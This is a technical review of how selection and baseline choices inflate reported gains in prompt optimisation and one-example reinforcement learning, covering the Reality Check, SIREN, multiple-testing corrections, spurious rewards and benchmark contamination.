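Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, applied the Reality Check to prompt optimisation. They wanted to know whether optimised prompts help the group of items on which a model does worst. They used three benchmarks:

- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and its groups are eight identities that a comment may mention, such as a religion or a race.
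- MultiNLI, in their version, asks whether one sentence contradicts another, and its groups are ten genres of text.
- The third benchmark asks about toxicity in six languages.

They scored each prompt by its accuracy on the worst group. For each group, they averaged the accuracy on the two labels, so that a prompt couldn't gain simply by making the model say "toxic" more often.

For each benchmark they collected 20 to 36 prompts. Most came from automatic optimisers, and eleven were one-line edits that changed only how strict the starting prompt was. Gemma 3 12B, a model from Google, answered the items. The results, in percentage points:

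| Benchmark | Prompts | Best gain | Best gain expected by chance | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CivilComments | 36 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.74 |
| MultiNLI | 33 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.014 |
| Multilingual toxicity | 20 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 0.13 |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts gained less than the best of 36 equally good prompts would gain on average by luck alone, and only the MultiNLI gain passed the test.

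Chance gains were large even though these test sets had about 2,900 to 5,000 items, because each group holds only a fraction of the items and taking the worst group adds a second selection. They were about three times as large for the worst group as for accuracy on the whole test. When Marchenko and Somov divided the MultiNLI items into ten random groups, the number of optimised prompts with significant gains fell from 17 out of 22 to none, although the answers were the same. Dividing the items into groups doesn't fully explain the CivilComments results, however, because no prompt significantly improved accuracy on that test as a whole.

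Taking the minimum can also hide an improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language at the start, from 72.1% to 78.2%. But German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the worst, so the reported gain in the minimum was 2.4 points, not 6.1. Reporting the change for the group that was worst at the start, alongside the change in the minimum, shows the full improvement for that group.

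Four optimised prompts, two for MultiNLI and two for Amharic, significantly improved accuracy on the group that initially had the lowest accuracy. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the four gains carried over to either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. The selection effect can explain why a gain shrinks towards zero in a new test, but not a significant loss. The prompts seem to have suited the particular mistakes that Gemma made. Although there were only four prompts, they show that a gain can remain significant after correction for the number of attempts and still apply to only one model.

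### SIREN: scoring the choice along with the prompt

The Reality Check tests whether there is a gain without correcting its size. Scoring the winner on items that played no part in choosing it does correct the size, but a single split leaves fewer items for each purpose and depends on which items fall on which side. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a way to use many splits of the same items. Their method, SIREN, begins once the search for prompts is over:

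1. Freeze the shortlist of candidate prompts. Nobody may add or rewrite a prompt after this point.
2. Take a pool of items that the search did not use, and divide it at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half, and turn the scores into weights that favour the higher-scoring prompts.
4. Score every prompt on the second half, and average those scores using the weights from step 3.
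5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.
6. Calculate an interval with a bootstrap that randomly changes how much each item counts. The calculation includes an item's effect on the weights as well as its effect on the final scores.

Each split uses the first half of the items to choose a prompt and the second half to evaluate it, so a lucky score in the first half doesn't inflate the result from the second. Because the bootstrap works on stored scores, researchers don't have to repeat the prompt search.

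The weights come from a formula called softmax. If prompt *k* has a score of *sₖ*, between 0 and 1, its weight is

*wₖ* = exp( *sₖ* / *τ* ) / Σ exp( *sⱼ* / *τ* )

The sum runs over all the prompts on the shortlist. A small value of the setting *τ* puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring prompt, while a large value spreads the weight evenly.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro with eleven open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets, which makes 176 combinations. Each shortlist had six or ten prompts, and the evaluation pools had over 1,000 items. They compared each reported score with a reference value for the softmax-weighted choice. The average errors, in percentage points:

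| Subject and search method | Score of the best prompt | SIREN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Maths, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

The best prompt's score also correctly indicated in only 109 of the 176 cases whether tuning had improved on the default prompt, compared with 167 for SIREN.

This comparison makes the ordinary method look worse than it is. The experiments set *τ* to 1, so a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%. The reference value is therefore close to the average accuracy of the shortlist, and the best prompt should score higher than that even without any luck. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were almost the same (0.22 points for the best prompt's score, 0.24 for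 SIREN), and both methods judged the benefit of tuning correctly in 165 of 176 cases. So most of the one-to-three-point difference in the table seems to arise because the two methods estimate different quantities. There was little selection effect to remove, because the experiments used over 1,000 items and at most ten prompts.

The mathematical guarantee for SIREN's intervals requires a shortlist fixed independently of the evaluation pool, independent items, and a pool that is large compared with the number of prompts and splits. It also requires a smooth rule for turning scores into weights, such as softmax. Always choosing the single best prompt is not smooth, because a tiny change in one score can switch the choice. In a simulation with two prompts of similar quality, 95% intervals for choosing the single best prompt contained the true value only 89.8% of the time in the worst case, compared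 with at least 93.7% for softmax.

SIREN's guarantee covers only the frozen shortlist, not the search that produced it. A second search might produce a better or worse shortlist, and SIREN's interval doesn't account for that variation. The simulations that checked its intervals used pools of 100 to 2,000 items, so they offer little support for using SIREN on a pool of 40.

### Choosing a remedy

The right correction depends on what the researchers want to claim:

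| Remedy | When it is enough | What it leaves unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh test set, used once | The claim concerns the final prompt, however many attempts came before | Too few items still give a wide interval |
| Maximum random baseline | The claim is that the best of *t* prompts beats guessing | Whether it beats another prompt |
| Random search with equal attempts | The claim is that a search method beats trying prompts at random | The winner's accuracy on new items |
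| Reality Check | The claim is that the best of a known set beats the starting prompt | The size of the gain |
| Bonferroni or Holm correction | The claims concern several separate prompts or tasks | The size of each gain |
| Preregistration | The risk is that researchers choose the analysis after seeing results | Chance, and selection among the planned candidates |

A fresh test set is the best remedy where labelling new items is practical, because it works even if nobody counted the attempts. But it must be large enough to be useful. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each search on 64 items that the search had not used. This removed the average bias from the estimated gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which was still as large as a typical gain. The hypothetical group would need about 136 new items for a good chance of detecting a 12.5-point gain.

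Without new items, researchers have to correct the scores they already have. If they run 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no prompt is better than the baseline, they have a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Bonferroni's correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0025 here. To meet it, the hypothetical group's new prompt would have had to win all eleven disagreements. Holm's version compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by 20, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real gains. Both versions can be needlessly strict when the prompts behave alike, and the Reality Check has an advantage in that case.

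Corrections of this kind are for the final report. Using a significance test to approve each step of a search can make the results worse. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 items, accepting a new instruction only if it passed McNemar's test reduced the held-out gain by 7.4 points with one model and 12.3 with another, compared with accepting any improvement. A test on so few items can rarely confirm a real gain, so the rule rejected useful changes too. The test's error rate also no longer held, because the search picked the best of four candidates before testing and reused the same items in every round. Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half didn't improve the results either.

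Comparing a method with a random search that makes the same number of attempts needs no such correction, because selection inflates both best scores. This works only if the two sets of prompts vary to a similar degree, since the best score from a more varied set benefits more from luck.

Preregistration means writing down the method, data, metric and analysis in a dated plan before collecting the results. It deals with choices that no formula can account for, such as dropping a task, changing the metric or stopping when the result looks good. Marchenko and Somov registered 18 predictions for their follow-up studies. Five held, nine failed and four held in part. They counted one prediction as a failure even though recalculating a threshold after seeing the outcome would have made it a success.

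Similarly, in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs with three seeds, searches on a small set of items seemed to lower accuracy on the bank queries from its starting level. The preregistered study used eight new seeds and found no clear loss. Later they added four seeds to another experiment after seeing its first results, and they labelled the combined analysis as exploratory. A plan can allow such additions, and readers can use it to see which results came from them.

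### Which attempts to disclose

The correction depends on the number of candidates whose scores on the *reported* items could have influenced what the researchers reported. For the test score, that number is one if the hypothetical group scored 20 sets of examples on its validation cases and ran only the best set on the 40 test items, but 20 if it looked at the test scores of all 20 sets. Abandoned versions count, and so do different seeds, numbers of examples, scoring scripts and checkpoints (saved stages of a training run) if the group would have reported whichever did best.

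Few papers report how many times they used the validation set. Yauney and Mimno checked a random sample of 20 papers on in-context learning from a 2023 conference. Six mentioned trying several prompts, three said they reported the best score, and only one of those three gave the number of times.

*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the Reality Check and similar corrections assume that researchers know how many attempts they made, while in modern machine learning the number is often implicit or hidden by the way each attempt builds on earlier ones. An optimiser's log may list 91 finished prompts but omit the ideas that its developers rejected on the same benchmark months earlier. An approximate number is still much better than none, because the selection effect grows slowly with the number of attempts. On 40 items, going from one guesser to 20 raises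 the expected best score by about 15 points, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 5. If even the rough size of the search is unknown, only a test on fresh items can show whether the best score reflects more than selection.

Readers also need to know the number of attempts for the baseline. Xu, Zhang and colleagues simulated two systems whose prompts were all equally good and scored them on the same 500 items. Neither system had an advantage when each reported the best of three prompts, but when one reported the best of 50 and the other the best of three, the system with 50 prompts scored higher 94% of the time.

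## Applying the tests to reinforcement learning from one example

Wang and colleagues doubled a small model's accuracy on MATH500, a gain of 37.6 points, by training it on one maths problem. Chance can't account for a gain that large on 500 items. Even if the trained and untrained models disagreed on 45% of the items, the 95% interval would run from about 33 to 42 points. The cause of the gain is less clear. The model may have learned something from the problem, or the training may have removed an obstacle that a better prompt would also have removed.

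### How a model can train on one problem

In this method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model made 1,024 attempts at every step, eight for each of the 128 copies of the problem. An algorithm called GRPO then compared each answer with the others in its group of eight:

advantage = ( reward − average reward in the group ) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

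If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and the tokens in the wrong answers less likely. The model then writes 1,024 new answers. After 2,000 steps it has made about two million attempts at one problem. The example supplies only a question and a label, and the model writes all the text it learns from.

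If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so training requires a problem that the model sometimes solves. In one problem that Wang and colleagues used, the task is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The last step is the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.7, but the dataset's label is 12.8, so training rewarded a slightly wrong answer. Before any training, the model could solve the problem, answering 12.7 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%.

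Accuracy on the sail problem approached 100% within 100 steps, yet the average benchmark score rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Wang and colleagues explain that part of the training objective encourages varied output, so the model still makes an occasional mistake, which keeps some of the advantages above or below zero. By step 1,860, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, but its answers to test items stayed readable, and 74% of its MATH500 answers were correct.

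### Six benchmarks and a hundred saved versions

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly before training, after training on the sail problem alone, and after training on a pool of 1,209 problems that includes it.

| Benchmark | Items | Before | One problem | 1,209 problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
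| MATH500 | 500 | 36.0 | 72.8 | 73.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 22.2 | 33.5 | 33.6 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 8.1 | 29.8 | 32.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 28.1 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 17.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 4.6 | 7.1 | 8.3 |
| Average | | 17.6 | 35.0 | 35.9 |

The three competition sets have only 100 problems in total but make up half of the average. On AIME 2025, the gain is less than one problem, averaged over eight runs. The evidence for a large gain comes mostly from the three larger benchmarks.

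Training on one problem worked about as well as training on 1,209, at least on MATH500. If the two trained models disagree on 15% of the items, the 90% interval for the difference between their scores is about −2 to +4 points.

Wang and colleagues chose the sail problem by ranking the whole pool, not at random. They first trained the model on the pool for 500 steps, recorded how often it solved each problem in each pass through the data, and ranked the problems by how much that success rate varied. The sail problem came first. They then trained the model separately on each of 14 problems, and the published 73.6% came from training on a geometry problem ranked 13th. They saved the model every 20 steps, for up to 2,000 steps, and reported the version with the best average on the six test benchmarks.

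The "one-shot" result depends on 1,209 labels and on the test answers, so it is not true few-shot learning as Perez and colleagues define it. Wang and colleagues present it as an observation about what one example can do, and they point out that it saves no computation. The selection matters less for that purpose, but picking the best of 100 saved versions still inflates the score. If equally good versions disagree on 10% of the MATH500 items, the best of 100 scores about 2.5 points above the average. That is small compared with the 37-point gain, but larger than the difference in score between training on one problem and training on 1,209.

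### Learning to finish the answer

The scoring program looks for a final answer inside a box command. Before training, only about 60% of the model's MATH500 answers contained one. By step 60 the share was 97%, and accuracy had already reached 69.8%. Wang and colleagues therefore tested several kinds of training or prompting that could fix the format without teaching any mathematics:

| What the model received | MATH500 | Average of six |
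| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The sail problem and a solution in the prompt, no training | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| 20 steps of training for varied output, no reward | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| A reward for any answer the program could read | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| A reward for matching the label | 72.8 | 35.0 |

The format reward alone produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. The label accounts for the remaining 7.4 points on MATH500 and 5.8 points on average.

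Format problems include repetition as well as unboxed answers. A second language model looked for the correct answer anywhere in the untrained model's responses and found it in only 35.8% of them, so the untrained model wasn't simply leaving right answers unboxed. But about 40% of its responses ended in repetition, which can prevent it from reaching an answer. A format reward would also discourage repetition.

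Changing the label gave a similar estimate of what the correct answer adds, about 10 points. The model's best MATH500 score was 73 to 75% when the label was roughly correct (12.7 or 12.8), compared with 64.4% when the label was a number the model never produces, so it never earned a reward. The best score was 57.0% when the label was 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gives.

The rest of the problem seems to matter too. When Wang and colleagues trained the model only to calculate the cube root of 2,048, it averaged 30.0 on the six benchmarks, barely more than with the format reward. They suggest that the full problem gives the model more room to try different ways of reasoning. But this compares only two problems, and scores varied a good deal from problem to problem.

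### Different starting scores for the same model

The reported gain also depends on how well the researchers ran the untrained model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Wang and colleagues. In most of them, the untrained models scored well below their results in official releases or standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained one did when properly tested. They concede that the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the official scores come from few-shot prompts.

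The discrepancy can be large. Wang and colleagues reported a starting score of 51.0% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported 49.4%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% when they re-tested the model. One cause seems to be the chat template, a set of markers that divides text into turns of a conversation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the template sharply lowers this model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brings the model back to the score it had without the template.

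One-example training took the 7B model to 79.2%, which is 28.2 points above Wang and colleagues' starting score but only 14.9 above the re-test. Their paper also reports the most demanding baseline, the untrained 7B model with the sail problem and a model-written solution in its prompt. It scored 75.4% on MATH500 and averaged 37.4% over the six benchmarks, compared with 40.2% after training. Prompting alone therefore produced about 84% of the average gain. With four examples from Qwen's official evaluation software instead, the untrained model scored only 59.2% on MATH500, so a researcher who used only that baseline would have credited the training with a much larger gain.

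DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B raises the same problem. With a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, its MATH500 score rose from 71.0% to 78.0% after training on the sail problem. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% for the model without this training when the limit was 32,768 tokens. The training may have taught the model to finish sooner, which is useful, rather than improved its mathematical ability.

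### One chosen problem against one random problem

Wang and colleagues tried 14 problems separately. Two almost never earned the model a reward, one because its label was wrong and the other because it was too hard. Training on each of the other 12 brought the model's MATH500 score to between 64.0% and 74.4%. The problem that their selection rule ranked last of all 1,209 reached 72.2%, better than all but two of the others, so the ranking seems to be a weak guide to which problem will work.

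In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the rule with random choice. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on one problem chosen by the rule, one random problem, two random problems, or a full dataset. They also tried random rewards, which are right or wrong by chance. They used maths problems for maths and puzzles from the SynLogic collection for logic. "Operation" is a set of puzzles from another benchmark, KOR-Bench.

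| Training | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, Operation | Llama, SynLogic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| One random problem | 58.7 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.5 | 73.6 | 0.8 |
| Two random problems | 63.0 | 67.2 | 2.4 | 33.1 | 70.0 | 0.8 |
| One chosen problem | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 69.2 | 0.8 |
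| Full dataset | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 76.0 | 21.0 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the selection rule has limited impact. The table can't really settle this, since it contains only one chosen problem and one random problem per subject. For Qwen on MATH500, the chosen problem leads by 6.5 points. Among the 12 usable problems in Wang and colleagues' experiment, scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points. If that holds here, two problems picked at random would differ by 6.5 points or more about a quarter of the time. Testing whether the rule beats random choice would take perhaps a dozen random problems.

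Their other conclusion, that one example helps when the model is already good at the task, has better support. They measure how good a model is by how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. With one example, Qwen improved greatly on maths and both models improved on Operation, but Llama gained nothing on MATH500 and neither model gained on SynLogic. Training on the full dataset raised Qwen's SynLogic score from 1.5% to 42.6%, so the model could learn these puzzles from more examples.

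The SynLogic failure was partly due to the model's initial success rate of zero on the chosen puzzle, which left it with no rewards to learn from. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore tried two more puzzles that the models solved in one to five of 16 attempts. Both models soon learned to solve them and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a model learning something specific from an example.

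### Rewards from a coin toss

In the table above, Qwen scored 58.7% on MATH500 after training on one random maths problem with a correct label, and 57.5% after training with random rewards. Llama scored 69.2% on Operation with either the chosen puzzle or random rewards. In these cases, the correct label seems to have added almost nothing.

Shao and colleagues had found this pattern earlier with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The gains on MATH500 after 300 steps were:

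| Reward | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, one problem only | 26.0 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

One-example training beats the coin toss by only 4.6 points, or 23 items. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the coin toss was applied to many problems. The closest control would apply it to answers to the single training problem.

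In Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, random and wrong rewards produced no gain or made performance worse, while correct rewards still helped in some cases. Shao and colleagues also repeated one-example training on ten models. It worked consistently on the Qwen models but often produced no gain on the others. Wang and colleagues had reported a small gain with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the sail problem raised its MATH500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, but ten steps of training for varied output, with no reward, raised it to 47.8%.

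Rewards assigned by coin toss carry no information about mathematics, so any improvement has to come from the model or the training algorithm. A later version of *Spurious Rewards*, presented at ICML 2026, traces the improvement to a limit that GRPO puts on each update. The algorithm stops reinforcing a change once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a set range, for instance 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the range, random rewards raise and lower the token's probability about equally, so the effects cancel. Below 0.8 only the upward pushes remain, and above 1.2 only the downward ones.

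Wu, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two tokens. A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 can drift past either limit, 0.4 or 0.6. If the starting probability is 0.85, the token can fall below its lower limit of 0.68 but can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, because no probability exceeds 1, so only the upward correction applies. Over many steps, random rewards make the model's most likely continuations even more likely.

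Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in Python code, which it writes but can't run. It did so in 65% of its MATH500 answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Shao and colleagues found that other ways of encouraging code, including changing the prompt, also raised the model's score.

### Contamination as a rival explanation

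The favourite continuation could also be a memorised answer. To test this, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models only the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem exactly. Qwen's results on MATH500 are hard to explain unless its training data included MATH500 text.

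Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 operations, which no model could have seen, and trained the Qwen model on 700 of each kind. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, its results were unstable and showed no reliable gain. They conclude that spurious rewards improve MATH500 scores by leading the model to retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis.

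The arithmetic test is weaker evidence than the completion test because it differs from MATH500 in more ways than being new. Its problems have long decimal answers, and the reward gives partial credit for close answers. A training method could therefore fail on it for reasons unrelated to memorization.

Several results suggest that contamination is only part of the explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of Minerva Math problems when given the first 60% of their text, yet training on the sail problem raised its score on that benchmark from 11.0% to 27.9%. Putting the problem in the prompt raised it to 30.1%. Wu, Wang and colleagues found no verbatim completions for Operation, and training with random rewards nearly doubled Qwen's score on it. They argue that the model's strength in the task matters more than leaked items. A benchmark can leak in forms that a completion test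 misses, so these results don't prove that either set is clean.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 on an instruction to solve the maths problem, followed by a string of random tokens in place of the problem. A coin toss decided the reward. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The model can't have learned the mathematics from its training input, which contained no real problem. Random tokens without the instruction had a sharply different effect. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen.

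Researchers have not yet agreed on a mechanism. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) lists three competing explanations: the update limit, contamination and the strength of the model. It considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models. In all three explanations, the model already had what it needed, so the choice among them matters less for judging a one-example claim.

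### Two one-example claims from 2026

Later papers extend the claim beyond maths. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVR on one problem and tested it on physics, biology and other subjects as well. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3 models on one unanswerable question to make them decline such questions more often.

| | *One Sample to Rule Them All* | *AbstentionOPSD* |
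| --- | --- | --- |
| Test size | Several thousand items, including 500 from MATH500 and 1,500 from SuperGPQA | 744 items, of which 404 are unanswerable |
| Runs | One score per training problem in the main table; 32 attempts per item on AIME, one elsewhere | One score per training question in the main tables; one attempt per item |
| Choice of example | From scores that required training on a full dataset, or written by stronger models and picked for its range of skills | A payphone question, ranked 541st of 599 by the paper's own selection score |
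| Random examples | None in the main table | None in the main tables, which have six questions from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking |

Li, Huang and colleagues report that the average score over eight subject groups rose from 6.4% to 30.8% after training on their best problem, compared with 19.5% for the full MATH set and 25.0% for 1,389 selected MATH problems. Choosing the best of 13 problems inflates the 30.8%, but 12 of the 13 gave better results than both larger datasets, which is more convincing than the maximum.

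The starting scores suggest that format accounts for much of this. The untrained model got 5.1% of the biology questions right. Most such questions in the benchmarks are multiple-choice with about ten options at most, so guessing would score around 10%, and a model that does worse is probably failing to give a readable answer. The untrained model scored 40.3% with one prealgebra problem in the prompt, and training on the best single problem raised the score to 55.1%. In maths, where the untrained model scored 20.4%, training on the best overall problem gave about the same result as training on the 1,389 problems (38.3% against 38.0%).

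That problem is to calculate how many photons it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. The answer key gives two. By the problem's figures, two photons supply only 598.5 of the 600 kilojoules per mole required, so the answer should be three. As with the sail problem, the model improved while being rewarded for a wrong answer, so the gain probably did not come from learning the chemistry or physics in the problem.

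Li and Gu didn't use rewards. They took a frozen copy of the model, told it to abstain if a question was unanswerable, and trained the original to match the copy's token probabilities without seeing that instruction. Ten updates on the payphone question, which leaves out the initial price per minute, gave these scores on the 744 items:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
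| Untrained | 67.7 | 66.9 | 68.0 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 75.5 | 81.9 | 83.9 |
| One pass over about 1,120 questions | 75.4 | 82.8 | 84.7 |
| One question | 73.1 | 86.6 | 87.4 |

The two larger models scored higher after training on one question than after training on the mixed dataset of 1,125. The 4B model got 28 more items right, a difference that would be statistically significant if the two methods gave different results on 15% of the items or fewer. But about two fifths of the mixed dataset is answerable questions, which teach the model little about abstaining. After one pass over only the unanswerable questions, the 4B model scored 86.0%, four or five items below its score with one question.

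The payphone question also did better than the six ranked questions. The two middle-ranked questions averaged 81.9%, the same as the instruction in the prompt, and the bottom two gave no clear gain. A typical unanswerable question may therefore match prompting but not beat the larger dataset.

The result also depends on the proportion of unanswerable items in the test. After training on one question, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 86.1% on unanswerable items but fell from 90.6% to 87.1% on answerable ones. If only 10% of the test items had been unanswerable, the model would have scored 87.0% after training on one question and 88.7% after training on the mixed dataset.

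Li and Gu's controls for what the example contributed are better than those in most of the earlier work. Restoring the missing price, with every other word unchanged, removed the gain (66.1%), while using five short questions with no mathematical content as training examples gave an average of 80.7%. The effect depends on the missing information, not on the arithmetic. The model could already detect missing information before training. A simple classifier reading its internal activations could separate answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, and it worked equally well after training. Before training, the 4B model often pointed out in its reasoning that something was missing, but still answered in 42.7% of those cases. After training, it did so in 4.5%.

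### What the single problem added

Most of the gain in these experiments came from abilities the models already had. Wang and colleagues also say that one example adds almost no knowledge. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, training with a reward that ignored whether the answer was right also produced about 29 points of the 37-point gain. For the 7B model, a prompt alone could produce most of the gain.

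The remaining 7 to 10 points for the smaller model are the best estimate of what a roughly correct label added. Even this gain may not mean that the model learned new mathematics. Rewarding right answers could also teach it to use its more reliable methods more often, and it could already solve the sail problem. The improvement on logic puzzles of the same type looks more like learning from the example, but it didn't extend to other types.

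One-example training therefore shows what a model can do once it answers in a suitable form, and it needs very few labels, though it may still take a lot of computation. It is poor evidence that large datasets are unnecessary. On SynLogic, where the models had little existing ability to draw out, training on the full dataset raised scores by 20 to 41 points, while training on single puzzles did not raise them.
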